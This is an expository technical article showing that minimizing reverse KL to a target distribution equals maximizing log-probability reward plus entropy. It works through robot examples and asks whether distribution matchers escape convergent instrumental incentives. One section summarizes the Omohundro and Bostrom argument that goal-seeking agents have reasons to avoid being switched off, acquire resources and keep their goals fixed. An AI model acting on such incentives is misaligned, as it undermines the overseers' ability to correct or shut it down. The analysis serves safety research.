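# Reverse-KL distribution matching as entropy-regularized reward maximization

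## Goals written as probability distributions

The designer of an agent, such as a factory controller or a learning robot, has to specify what it should bring about. Economics, control engineering and machine learning usually use a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent chooses whatever gives the highest reward on average. A less familiar way is to write the goal as a probability distribution, which specifies how probable each course of events should be. The agent then acts to bring the actual probabilities as close as possible to the specified ones. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler published in 1951.

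An agent that matches a target distribution by minimizing reverse KL, the version of the divergence that most of this work uses, also maximizes a reward. That reward is the logarithm of the probability that the designer assigned to what happens, plus a bonus for unpredictability. This matters for AI safety because, according to an older argument, reward maximizers of nearly any kind have reasons to stay switched on and gather resources. At least one researcher has proposed distribution matching as a way to avoid the faults of reward maximization. If matching is reward maximization in another notation, the older argument may apply to it too.

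### A robot with two corridors

For example, a hospital delivery robot might make one trip a day, through either the north or the south corridor. To spread the traffic, the managers want it to take the north corridor on 80% of days and the south corridor on 20%. These percentages form a probability distribution, called the target distribution, p*, because it expresses the goal.

The robot's policy is its rule for choosing, which gives the probability of each action in each state of the world. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions from start to end. For a single trip that is just the starting point, the choice of corridor and the arrival. The policy does not settle the probabilities of trajectories by itself, since the environment also has a say. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, write the probability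 of a trajectory as a product:

probability of the starting state × (policy's probability of the action × environment's probability of the next state), with one such bracket for every time step.

The result is the actual distribution, q. Suppose the robot always picks north, but each day a faulty door has a 50% chance of diverting it south. The policy is deterministic, but q is still 50/50. No policy can reach the target with that door in place.

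Two quantities describe these distributions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: it is the average, over outcomes, of minus the logarithm of their probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A certain outcome has entropy zero, and a fair coin has ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the most that two outcomes allow. KL divergence compares one distribution with another:

KL(q || p*) = average under q of [log q − log p*]

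Kárný and Guy (2006), in *Fully probabilistic control design*, state the property that makes this usable as a goal: the divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not symmetric, though. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, call the form above, with the average taken over what actually happens, the reverse KL. Forward KL, KL(p* || q), takes the average under the target instead. (The labels are not uniform. Bhole and colleagues attach "forward" to the direction that Hafner and colleagues call reverse.) For the robot the numbers, in nats, are these:

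| Trips by the north corridor | Entropy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.193 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.223 | infinite |
| 0% | 0 | 1.609 | infinite |

A robot that never uses the south corridor is exactly as far from the target under reverse KL as one that tosses a coin. Its forward KL is infinite, because forward KL averages over the target, which includes south trips that the robot never makes. Reverse KL becomes infinite if the managers give the south corridor probability zero and the robot uses it one day in a thousand. An agent that minimizes reverse KL (a distribution matcher, for short) can therefore neglect part of the target with only a modest increase in divergence, but its divergence is infinite if it gives any probability to something the target excludes.

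Hafner and colleagues convert rewards into a target distribution by making each outcome's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so one extra unit of reward makes an outcome about 2.7 times as probable. Taking the logarithm of a target distribution p* converts it into a reward, which here is −0.223 for a trip north and −1.609 for a trip south.

### From control engineering to active inference

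Writing control goals as probability distributions began as a way to save computation. Control engineers traditionally choose a loss function and use dynamic programming to find the controller with the lowest expected loss. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last time step and quickly requires too much computation to be practical. In *Towards Fully Probabilistic Control Design*, Kárný (1996) proposed a controller that minimizes the KL divergence between the actual behaviour of the whole system, controller included, and a desired one. This gave simpler equations, and for linear systems with Gaussian noise the solution reduced to a Riccati equation, a standard tool in control engineering.

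Kárný and Guy later extended the method to systems whose state the controller cannot observe directly. Their optimal controller takes the designer's ideal probability for each action and scales it down according to the mismatch the action is likely to lead to. An action with ideal probability zero stays at zero, so the designer can impose hard limits. The method is still used under the name fully probabilistic design. Kárný and Molnárová (2025), in *Discounted fully probabilistic design of decision rules*, describe the target as high on desired behaviours, small on undesired ones and zero on forbidden ones.

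Emanuel Todorov arrived at the KL divergence independently, but used it to penalize control, first in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* and then in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (2009). A system has passive dynamics, which describe how it moves without control. The agent can change those probabilities, but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the controlled and passive dynamics. A separate cost on each state expresses the goal. His smallest example is a fair coin with a state cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Leaving the coin alone gives an average total of 0.5. Forcing tails every time gives a divergence penalty of 0.693, which is worse. The lowest total, about 0.38, comes from biasing the coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time.

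In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) showed that the cost and the penalty for steering can be combined into a single target. This target is the unsteered probability of each trajectory multiplied by the exponential of minus its cost, and solving the control problem means minimizing KL divergence to it. For Todorov's coin, the target, rescaled to sum to one, is 0.27 for heads and 0.73 for tails, which matches his answer. Kappen and colleagues also had a controller move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring. The optimal controller moved the first block left or right with equal probability, since neither direction is better. A controller that minimized only the cost could go left every time.

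The match is exact in these cases because the agent sets the transition probabilities itself, wherever the passive dynamics allow. Garrabé and Russo (2022), in *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control*, use this to distinguish KL control, which solves for the transitions directly, from fully probabilistic design, which solves for a randomized policy and takes the environment's dynamics as given. Like nearly any agent in the real world, the robot with the faulty door can choose its policy but can't set the transitions directly.

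A third version comes from neuroscience. In active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour associated with Karl Friston, an organism acts to make its expectations come true. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) used this idea to solve the mountain-car problem, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They stressed that they had not needed any notion of reward, value or utility. In *The anatomy of choice*, Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013) had agents minimize the KL divergence between the states they could reach and the states they believed they should occupy. They immediately noted that this divergence splits into expected utility and entropy, which brought utility back into the research programme as the logarithm of a probability.

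Current active inference, however, involves more than distribution matching. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2025) describes an objective that includes both the divergence and a second term, ambiguity, which is how little the agent's observations will reveal about the hidden state of the world. The agent behaves as a distribution matcher only when ambiguity is the same whatever it does.

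Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, has methods similar to these under several names, including KL control and maximum entropy reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) reviews several of them and concludes that their derivations differ but their underlying objective is the same.

### Millidge's case for matching over maximizing

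Beren Millidge connected this work to AI safety, which it had not addressed, by building on a distinction from an earlier paper about exploration. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) separates two things an agent could do with a target distribution. Under an evidence objective, it only maximizes the expected log-reward. Under a divergence objective, it minimizes reverse KL. The hospital robot would go north every day under the first and on 80% of days under the second. In the paper's simulation, the target had two humps, centred on 1 and 4. The evidence objective concentrated all the agent's probability in a narrow spike at the target's highest point, while the divergence objective reproduced both humps almost perfectly.

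They connect this with a puzzle from psychology. When people repeatedly choose between an option that pays off 90% of the time and one that pays off 10% of the time, they often pick the poorer option on about a tenth of the trials, although they would earn more by always picking the better one. Millidge and colleagues argue that divergence minimization produces exactly this behaviour, which it does if the target gives the two choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A different target would give a different split, so the explanation depends heavily on where the target comes from.

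In 2022 Millidge proposed that AI agents should match distributions instead of maximizing reward. His main reason is that any reward function, whether written by people or learned from data, will contain mistakes, and the highest-scoring outcome is a likely place to find one. A maximizer seeks out that outcome, whereas a matcher spends most of its time among the many outcomes that score well without being extreme. For the corridor robot, the most probable sequence over 100 days under the target is north every time, with a probability of about one in five billion. The evidence objective selects that sequence with certainty. A matcher would in practice never produce it, and would instead make around 80 trips north in some irregular order.

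Matching greatly reduces the effect of small errors in the reward but does little about large ones. Suppose there are a thousand acceptable outcomes with reward 0 and one harmful outcome that the reward function wrongly scores at 3. A maximizer always picks the harmful outcome, while a matcher that can reach its target picks it about 2% of the time. If the mistaken score is 10 instead, the matcher picks the harmful outcome 96% of the time, because the exponential of 10 is about 22,000. Whether an error counts as small depends on the scale the designer chose for the rewards.

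Millidge also presents matching as a natural form of satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on something good enough. When a reward function has many acceptable solutions, a matcher gives all of them a serious chance. Better outcomes still get more probability, in proportion to the exponential of their reward, unlike under a fixed threshold of "good enough".

His remaining reason, which seems the weakest, is that an entropy bonus should steer an agent away from many of the disasters people fear from advanced AI, because those disasters are very uniform and so low in entropy. The stock example is an agent that turns everything within its reach into paperclips. But the entropy in the objective belongs to the distribution over futures. It measures how unpredictable the future is, which has little to do with how varied or pleasant any particular future would be. An agent that picked at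 random among a trillion different ways of wrecking a city would have plenty of entropy. The objective discourages the wreckage through the low probability that the target distribution gives it, and the designer chooses that probability.

Millidge himself describes the matching objective as mathematically equivalent to maximizing a reward while keeping the distribution over future states as spread out as possible. He expects that keeping the distribution spread out will change the agent's behaviour enough to matter.

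### Convergent instrumental incentives

Two papers gave the standard description of this behaviour. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of almost any design would protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals from being altered, unless their builders took care to counteract these tendencies. Nick Bostrom generalized the claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

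A convergent instrumental incentive is a reason to seek survival, resources or control that holds across many final goals, even if nobody writes it into them. A robot rewarded for the number of parcels it delivers has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't deliver parcels while it is off. It also has a reason to get a spare battery and a master key. A robot rewarded for clean floors has the same reasons. Later theorems on power-seeking formalize parts of this argument for reward maximizers.

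Bhole and colleagues observe that distribution matching reverses the usual order of design. Engineers normally choose an objective and get a distribution of trajectories as a by-product. Here they choose the distribution first, so Bhole and colleagues ask which traditional objective the agent is then pursuing. For reverse KL, it is expected log-reward plus entropy. The safety question is whether an agent with that objective has the incentives that Omohundro and Bostrom described, or whether the entropy term and the logarithm alter them. The hospital robot example offers some support for each possibility. Once the robot's trips run 80% north and 20% south, its divergence is zero, and no battery or master key can lower it further. But a robot that has been switched off makes no trips, and the managers' target gave that outcome zero probability.

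## Why minimizing reverse KL equals log-probability reward plus entropy

The equivalence takes only a few lines of algebra. A minus sign in front of reverse KL turns a divergence to minimize into a score to maximize, and the average under the actual distribution q then splits in two:

−KL(q || p*) = average under q of [log p* − log q]

= average under q of log p* + average under q of [−log q]

= expected log-reward + entropy of q

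The last line only names the two averages. Every step is exact, so any policy that minimizes reverse KL also maximizes the sum.

Take an agent that can bring about three outcomes and can, for now, set their probabilities freely. The target gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so their log-rewards are −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303. Here is how four ways of behaving score, in nats:

| Actual distribution | Expected log-reward | Entropy | Reverse KL |
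|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (always the likeliest) | −0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | −0.482 | 0.325 | 0.157 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (matching) | −0.802 | 0.802 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1.423 | 1.099 | 0.324 |

Always taking the most likely outcome gives the highest expected log-reward, and the evidence objective would select it, but the agent's reverse KL from the target is then 0.357 nats. Matching the target instead lowers the expected log-reward by 0.445 nats and adds 0.802 nats of entropy.

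The agent sometimes picks the third outcome, even though its log-reward is nearly two nats below the first's, because the added entropy can outweigh the lost reward. If an agent that always takes the first outcome moves 1% of the probability to the third, it loses 0.019 nats of expected log-reward and gains 0.056 nats of entropy. The entropy gain from each extra percentage point shrinks as the third outcome becomes more common. With the second outcome at 20%, moving more probability from the first to the third stops being worthwhile when the third reaches 10%.

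This depends on giving log-reward and entropy equal weight. Doubling the weight on entropy would make the best distribution about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and halving it would give about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Both distributions maximize log-reward plus some multiple of entropy, but neither matches the target.

### Turning a reward into a target

Most designers start from a reward r. They can add entropy to it with a weight T, called the temperature, so that the agent maximizes expected reward + T × entropy. The corresponding target is

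p*(outcome) = exp(r/T) / Z

where Z, the normalizing constant, is the sum of exp(r/T) over all outcomes and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives T log p* = r − T log Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

expected reward + T × entropy = T log Z − T × KL(q || p*)

The first term on the right does not contain q, so the agent cannot change it. Maximizing the left side is therefore the same as minimizing the divergence.

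Rewards of 1.946, 0.693 and 0, for example, have exponentials of 7, 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, Z is 10 and the target is again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The best attainable score is log 10, or 2.303. An agent that always takes the first outcome scores 1.946, which falls short by 0.357, its divergence in the table. Adding 5 to every reward would multiply Z by about 148 and raise every score by 5, but the target would stay the same. (The constant does have to be the same for every complete trajectory. A bonus of 5 per time step changes nothing if all trajectories have equally many steps, but it favours the longer ones if they don't.)

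Dymetman (2026) shows in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that the target is the unique optimum because every other distribution has a positive divergence from it. The proof requires no calculus. He also notes that this solution has been found repeatedly. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists reached it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models rediscovered it largely independently.

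A designer who specifies a target distribution gets both the reward and the weight on entropy from it, whereas one who starts from a reward must decide to add entropy and then pick a temperature. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) calls the decision to add entropy a postulate. When only certain averages of a system are known, a theorem in probability singles out the maximum-entropy distribution as the likeliest one, but no such theorem requires an agent with a reward function to behave randomly.

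A common variant replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a base policy. As with Todorov's coin, the target is then the base probability times exp(r/T), rescaled to sum to one. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, proved this for language models, where the base is the model before fine-tuning. Their proof also shows that when the model can't represent the target exactly, the available policy with the highest penalized reward still has the lowest reverse KL. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that a policy's penalized reward falls short of the maximum by exactly the temperature T times its reverse KL from the target.

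*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that the penalty reduces to an ordinary entropy bonus when the base is uniform. With any other base, the objective favors staying close to the base (relative entropy) rather than being random (absolute entropy). For example, if the base gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the same three rewards produce a target of 0.41, 0.12 and 0.47, and the outcome with the lowest reward becomes the most probable. An almost deterministic base gives the agent hardly any incentive to be random.

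### Control as inference

Control as inference is the standard way to extend the equivalence to an agent that controls only its policy. It treats choosing actions as inferring them from evidence.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* introduces a yes-or-no variable for each time step, which records whether that step was optimal. The probability of a yes is exp(reward). That only works as a probability if rewards are never positive, but subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them takes care of this. One then supposes that every answer was yes and asks which trajectories were probably behind it. If all actions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

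p*(trajectory) = (1/Z) × probability of the starting state × (environment's probability of the next state × exp(reward)), with one such bracket for every time step.

This is the target. The actual distribution q has the same form, with the policy's probability of the action in place of exp(reward). Both contain the probability of the starting state and the environment's probabilities, so these cancel when one logarithm is subtracted from the other:

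log p* − log q = sum over steps of [reward − log policy] − log Z

The average of −log policy is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, so averaging under q gives

−KL(q || p*) = expected total reward + expected action entropy − log Z

However random the environment is, its transition probabilities cancel, provided that the target uses the true ones. Blumenthal and colleagues show the same cancellation and stress that the target may be unachievable, since a policy controls only the actions. In that case, the best policy produces the closest achievable distribution.

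We can find that policy by working backwards from the last step, where each action's probability is proportional to exp(reward). At earlier steps, a "soft" value replaces the reward in this formula. It is the immediate reward plus the reward and entropy that the agent can expect afterwards. Many practical algorithms estimate these values as they learn, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* notes that they therefore minimize KL to a target policy that changes during training. The target distribution over whole trajectories stays fixed.

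### The over-optimistic agent

Taking the inference too literally can easily lead to the wrong answer. Suppose the hospital robot can wait for the lift (reward 0) or cut across a loading bay. Crossing has a 10% chance of an early arrival (reward 5) and a 90% chance of a collision (reward −10). Its average reward is −8.5, so the robot should wait.

In the target, though, each trajectory's weight is its probability under the environment times the exponential of its reward. Waiting gets a weight of 1. Crossing safely gets 0.1 × exp(5), which is about 14.8, and crossing with a collision gets 0.9 × exp(−10), which is about 0.00004. After rescaling, the target assigns 94% of its probability to a safe crossing, 6% to waiting, and about three in a million to a collision. A robot that took its policy directly from this distribution would cross on 94% of its trips, and in reality would collide on 84%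 of all trips.

The error arose because the inference changed the environment's dynamics as well as the robot's actions. Given a good outcome, a robot that crossed almost certainly crossed safely, so the probability of a safe crossing rose from 10% to nearly 100%. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* interprets this as an agent that assumes it can change the dynamics, subject to a penalty that depends on how much it changes them. Here the penalty for turning a 10% chance into a certainty is log 10, or 2.303 nats. Subtracting it from the reward of 5 leaves about 2.7, well above the value of waiting.

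The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities at their true values in q and let only the policy vary. Crossing then has its true average value of −8.5, and the robot crosses about once in 5,000 trips. The target is unchanged and still has nearly all its probability on safe crossings, which no policy can produce reliably, and the best policy remains 2.76 nats away from it. A target of this kind is therefore a poor guide to how the agent will behave, because anyone reading it alone would expect the robot to cross on nearly every trip despite the risk.

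*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026) describes the failure in similar terms: the inferred distribution can concentrate on favourable states that the policy alone cannot produce. It builds on *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku et al., 2024), which compares the kinds of inference used for planning. They all share one term for rewards and dynamics and differ only in which entropies they add to it. The usual kind adds the joint entropy of the action and next state. The version the 2024 paper proposes for planning adds only the entropy of the next state given the action, so the agent gets no bonus for random actions.

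That change alone would not stop the delivery robot from choosing to cross. With rewards at full size, the planning version scores each action by the logarithm of its average exponentiated reward, and crossing still scores highest. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is risk-seeking in this form, and they recover ordinary expected-reward planning by shrinking the scale of the rewards towards zero. They conclude that the older kinds of inference are adequate for planning only when the environment has little randomness.

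### Actions, trajectories and outcomes

"Entropy" has now meant at least two different things. In the example with three outcomes it was the entropy of what happens, while in control as inference only the entropy of the agent's choices survives. A trajectory contains both the actions and the environment's responses, so for a fixed starting state its entropy is the sum of the two:

trajectory entropy = expected action entropy + expected entropy of the environment's responses

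Outcome entropy covers only the part of the trajectory that the designer cares about, such as where a parcel ends up. It can differ greatly from the entropy of the whole trajectory. An example is a hospital with four wards, where some parcels travel by robot and others go down a chute that sends each one to a random ward.

| Behaviour | Action entropy | Trajectory entropy | Outcome entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
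| Pick one of four routes at random, all leading to the same ward | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 |
| Always use the random chute | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Pick one of four routes to the chute at random, then use it | 1.386 | 2.773 | 1.386 |

Which entropy the agent maximizes depends on what the target covers. If the target is a distribution over final outcomes, the agent maximizes outcome entropy. If the target sets each trajectory's probability by its reward alone, the agent maximizes trajectory entropy, so randomness in the environment adds to its objective. If the target also includes the environment's true dynamics, only action entropy remains. Hafner and colleagues point out that if the target also includes the agent's own action probabilities, multiplied by the exponential of the reward, all the entropy cancels and the agent maximizes only expected reward.

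The choice of what the target distribution covers can change what an agent does, even when the designer specifies the same probabilities. The robot with the faulty door was supposed to make 80% of its trips by the north corridor, but the door diverts half of its attempts to go north. If the target covers only the corridor the robot ends up in, the robot should always try north. This produces a 50/50 split, the closest it can get to the target, and its policy has no entropy because all the randomness comes from the door.

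Now suppose the designer uses the same log-rewards, −0.223 for north and −1.609 for south, in a control-as-inference target. Trying north has an average reward of −0.916, and trying south has −1.609. With the bonus for action entropy, the best policy tries north on two thirds of days, so only a third of trips go north. The bonus adds randomness to the robot's choices when the door already made its trips too random, so the robot is now 0.511 nats from the managers' percentages, up from 0.223.

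Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that including the environment's dynamics in the target gives up direct control over what the agent will experience, since the environment then shapes the target as much as the reward does. They suggest removing the dynamics from the target, so that the agent aims for experiences in proportion to their exponentiated reward. Terms that depend on the environment's behaviour then no longer cancel and stay in the objective.

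Safety results about one kind of agent therefore don't automatically carry over to another. Millidge's argument for distribution matching depends on keeping the distribution over future states broad. Most maximum entropy reinforcement learning instead rewards a broad distribution over actions, which an agent can have while still steering towards a single result, as the robot does when it picks among four routes to the same ward.

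### Evidence and divergence objectives

The identity also makes the difference between the evidence and divergence objectives exact. Millidge and colleagues rearrange it to express each in terms of the other:

expected log-reward = −KL(q || p*) − entropy of q

An agent that maximizes expected log-reward alone therefore matches the target distribution but also prefers a predictable future. This objective coincides with pure distribution matching in the limit where the target has a single very sharp peak, because a distribution that matches such a target has almost no entropy.

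Their simulation with two humps shows what the extra term does. The humps were Gaussian (bell-shaped), with a variance of 1 for the one centred on 1 and 0.4 for the one centred on 4. The agent's predicted future was also made up of two Gaussians, whose means and variances it could adjust. (The paper prints the conversion from reward to target as exp(−r), which would make the worst outcome the most desired. It should be exp(r).)

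With equal weights, each hump holds half of the target's probability, but the one at 4 is narrower and so about 1.6 times as tall. The evidence objective depends only on height, so its spike was at that peak. If the designer widened the hump at 4 until its variance was well above 1, the other hump would be taller and the spike would move there, while the matcher would widen its own hump to fit.

Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because it can settle on a single peak of the target. This happens when the agent can't produce the whole target. An agent limited to one hump does better under reverse KL by fitting one of the target's two humps well, which leaves it roughly 0.6 nats from the target, than by stretching across the gap between them. An agent with two adjustable humps can fit both. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that the label is too simple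 for another reason. The reward, the base policy and the strength of the penalty together determine the target, and in common settings that target is itself concentrated, so an agent with a narrow range of behaviour may be matching its target faithfully.

Millidge and colleagues class control as inference as an evidence objective, even though its derivation minimizes a KL divergence, because its entropy term covers the agent's actions and not what it will observe. Expected reward plus action entropy is a lower bound on the log-probability that every step was optimal, which is the "evidence" in this setting. KL control matches a distribution over states and does include the entropy of what the agent will observe, so they class it as a divergence objective. Nuijten and colleagues show that if the action entropy is also removed from control as inference, planning maximizes the expected log-probability,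 under the designer's preferences, of the states reached, which is the evidence objective itself.

### Why forward KL is different

Forward KL splits into two parts just as easily:

KL(p* || q) = average under p* of log p* − average under p* of log q

The first part depends only on the target, so minimizing forward KL means maximizing the average of log q under the target. An ordinary expected reward weights each outcome's reward by how often the agent produces that outcome. Here the weights come from the target, and the agent's behaviour appears only inside the logarithm.

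When the agent can match the target exactly, minimizing forward or reverse KL leads to the same distribution. In *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used the same exponentiated-reward target as entropy-regularized reinforcement learning but minimized forward KL. They trained models on outputs sampled from this fixed target and improved on standard maximum-likelihood training in speech recognition and machine translation. For most agents, sampling from the target is difficult. Blumenthal and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing reverse KL, which needs only samples of the agent's own behaviour.

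Korbak and colleagues examined an algorithm for language models that minimizes forward KL, and found that each update has the same form as a reinforcement learning step with a reward of P/q, where P is the target before rescaling. But this reward depends on q, the agent's own probabilities. Averaging P/q under q cancels the q and leaves the sum of P. This sum is Z for every policy that gives each outcome some probability, so maximizing the average reward would not favor any of these policies over another.

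With reverse KL, the reward also depends on the policy's own probabilities, through the term −log q. Korbak and colleagues show that this dependence adds nothing to the expected gradient. Because probabilities always sum to one, the gradient of log q, averaged over the policy's own samples, is exactly zero. Each training step can therefore treat the combined reward as fixed and still use the correct gradient.

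The loading bay example shows how much the direction of the KL divergence matters when no policy can match the target. With the environment held at its true probabilities, the policy that minimizes forward KL copies the target's probabilities for each action, so the robot crosses on 94% of trips. Forward KL averages over the target distribution, in which crossings almost never end in a collision. In the real hospital, this robot's average reward is about −8, while the robot that minimizes reverse KL waits for the lift and gets almost exactly 0.

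## Whether the agent has a fixed reward function

Only one of the two terms in a distribution matcher's objective is a fixed reward. The designer sets the log-reward, log p*, in advance for each trajectory, but the entropy term adds −log q, which depends on the agent's own policy. The total for a given trajectory therefore falls as the agent takes it more often. For the hospital robot, whose target is 80% north and 20% south, the total for a trip north is log 0.8 − log q(north). That is 0.470 nats if the robot goes north on half of its trips, 0 if it goes north on 80% of them, and −0.213 if it goes north on 99%.

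Zugarová and Guy (2020), in *Similarity-based transfer learning of decision policies*, put this combined quantity where the reward would normally go. But earlier in the paper they define a reward as a function of the old state, the action and the new state. Their formula also contains the agent's decision rule, so it isn't a reward function by their own definition.

Garrabé and Russo describe the reward hypothesis as the assumption that one can state any decision problem as maximizing some reward. If distribution matching is an exception, results about reward maximizers need a new proof before they apply to agents that match a distribution.

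### A preference for randomizing

Expected utility theory gives a precise meaning to "having a fixed reward". Each outcome has a number, its utility, and the agent ranks lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) by their average utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences take this form if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Subramani, Williams and colleagues point out in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the theorem also covers sequential decisions if each outcome is a complete trajectory.

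A matcher satisfies three of the axioms if its target gives every outcome nonzero probability. It can compare any two lotteries, its preferences are never circular, and small changes in probability change its score only slightly. But it violates the independence axiom. If an agent likes A at least as much as B, independence requires it to like "A with probability x, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability x, otherwise C", for any C and x. The rationale is that C should make no difference because it is the same in both lotteries.

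Let A and C each be a certain trip north, B a certain trip south, and x 20%. The robot prefers A to B because its reverse KL is 0.223 nats for always going north and 1.609 nats for always going south. The lottery with A is a certain trip north. The lottery with B is 80% north and 20% south, which matches the target exactly and so has zero divergence. The robot therefore prefers the lottery with B even though it prefers A to B, which violates independence.

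With a fixed reward, a lottery's score is the average of its prizes' scores, so it can never exceed the best of them. Because entropy is concave, a mixture scores at least as high as the average of its parts, and usually higher. That is why the 80/20 lottery can score higher than either of its prizes. The randomness doesn't have to come from the robot. If the robot could only follow orders, orders from a suitably weighted die would score higher under the objective than orders from a manager who always says north.

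People sometimes prefer lotteries too. A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to simply giving the sweet to either child. The usual defence of expected utility is that the outcomes need a finer description, since getting the sweet after a fair toss is different from getting it through favouritism. One could likewise describe the robot's outcome as "went north, having had an 80% chance of doing so". This makes the reward fixed again, but only because the description of the outcome now includes the policy's probabilities. Any ranking of policies then counts as reward maximization, so calling the robot a reward maximizer gives us no way to predict what it will do.

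Subramani and colleagues leave open whether objectives that break the axioms are unreasonable. They compare 17 ways of specifying an objective by which rankings of policies each can express. One of the 17 is a reward minus a function of the agent's action probabilities, a form that includes the action-entropy bonus. They prove that this form can express tasks that ordinary rewards cannot. They also give an example without entropy, in which a designer may want some trajectory to happen with a probability of at least 50% but not care how far above 50% it is. No fixed reward can express this, because any reward that favours the trajectory also favours making it more likely.

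The comparison covers whole rankings of policies, not just the best one, because training often stops before reaching the best policy, and the ranking of imperfect policies then matters. Under the matcher's ranking, going north every day ties with tossing a fair coin, at 0.223 nats each. Any fixed reward that is higher for north than for south would rank going north every day above tossing the coin.

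### Leaving the action rule free

A small change to the target can remove this preference for randomizing. In fully probabilistic design, the target combines an ideal response of the environment to each action with an ideal rule for choosing actions. A designer with no preference among actions can set the ideal rule equal to whatever rule the agent ends up using, which Kárný calls leaving it to its fate. The agent's rule then appears in both q and p* and cancels. Kárný and Molnárová show that this leaves a loss for each transition, equal to the log of its actual probability minus the log of its ideal probability. The agent controls neither probability, so the loss is fixed. The problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, and its solution is deterministic.

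Suppose the hospital's doors all work, and the ideal response is 80% north and 20% south whichever way the robot turns. Turning north then has a loss of 0.223 and turning south a loss of 1.609, so the robot turns north every day, as it would under the evidence objective. If the designer instead specifies an even split as the ideal action rule, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its ideal probability times the exponential of minus its loss. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 for north and 0.5 × 0.2 for south, or 80% and 20% after rescaling. The designer gets the intended traffic only by specifying an action rule, even if that rule is an even split.

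Kárný and Molnárová warn that the obvious method for the reverse conversion, from any reward problem to a matching problem with a free action rule, fails. This method multiplies the environment's probabilities by the exponential of the reward and uses the result as the ideal response. The ideal probabilities must sum to one for each action separately, so each action needs its own normalizing constant, and the logarithm of that constant is added to the loss. The distortion is greatest when every action has a single certain result. Rescaling then gives that result an ideal probability of one, whatever its reward, so an agent choosing between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0 becomes indifferent.

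Kárný and Molnárová also offer a proof that some matching problems have no equivalent reward problem, but it rules out only reward problems with a single best action in every state. Those problems have a deterministic solution, while the best policy for a matching problem is generally random. The proof does not rule out reward problems with ties, in which a random policy can be among the best.

### The shadow reward

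There is in fact always a fixed reward for which the matcher's final policy is optimal. Call the best distribution the agent can achieve q₀, and define the shadow reward of a trajectory as log p* − log q₀. This looks like the combined reward from before, but q₀ is now held constant while the agent considers other policies. Adding and subtracting log q₀ inside the average gives, for any distribution q,

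−KL(q || p*) = average shadow reward under q − KL(q || q₀)

Suppose some other policy had a higher average shadow reward than q₀. The agent could follow that policy on a small fraction of occasions and keep to q₀ on the rest. The gain in shadow reward would be proportional to the fraction, but the divergence from q₀ would grow only with roughly the square of the fraction. For a small enough fraction the total would improve, which is impossible if q₀ was already the best. So no achievable policy beats q₀ on average shadow reward. (The argument needs q₀ to include everything that the agent can do and the target allows. It does, because the first sliver of probability given to an omitted trajectory always adds more entropy than it loses in log-reward.)

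If the agent matches its target exactly, q₀ equals p* and the shadow reward is zero for every trajectory, so every policy maximizes this reward, including the matching policy.

The faulty door is a more informative case because the robot's best policy there, always trying north, still produces a 50/50 split. The shadow reward is then log(0.8/0.5), or 0.470, for a trip north and log(0.2/0.5), or −0.916, for a trip south. The robot therefore has an incentive to try north, which earns −0.223 on average, while trying south earns −0.916. The table applies the formula to four possible traffic patterns, with results in nats. The last two can occur only after someone repairs the door.

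| Trips by the north corridor | Average shadow reward | Divergence from current behaviour | Actual score, −KL(q \|\| p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (current) | −0.223 | 0 | −0.223 |
| 0% | −0.916 | 0.693 | −1.609 |
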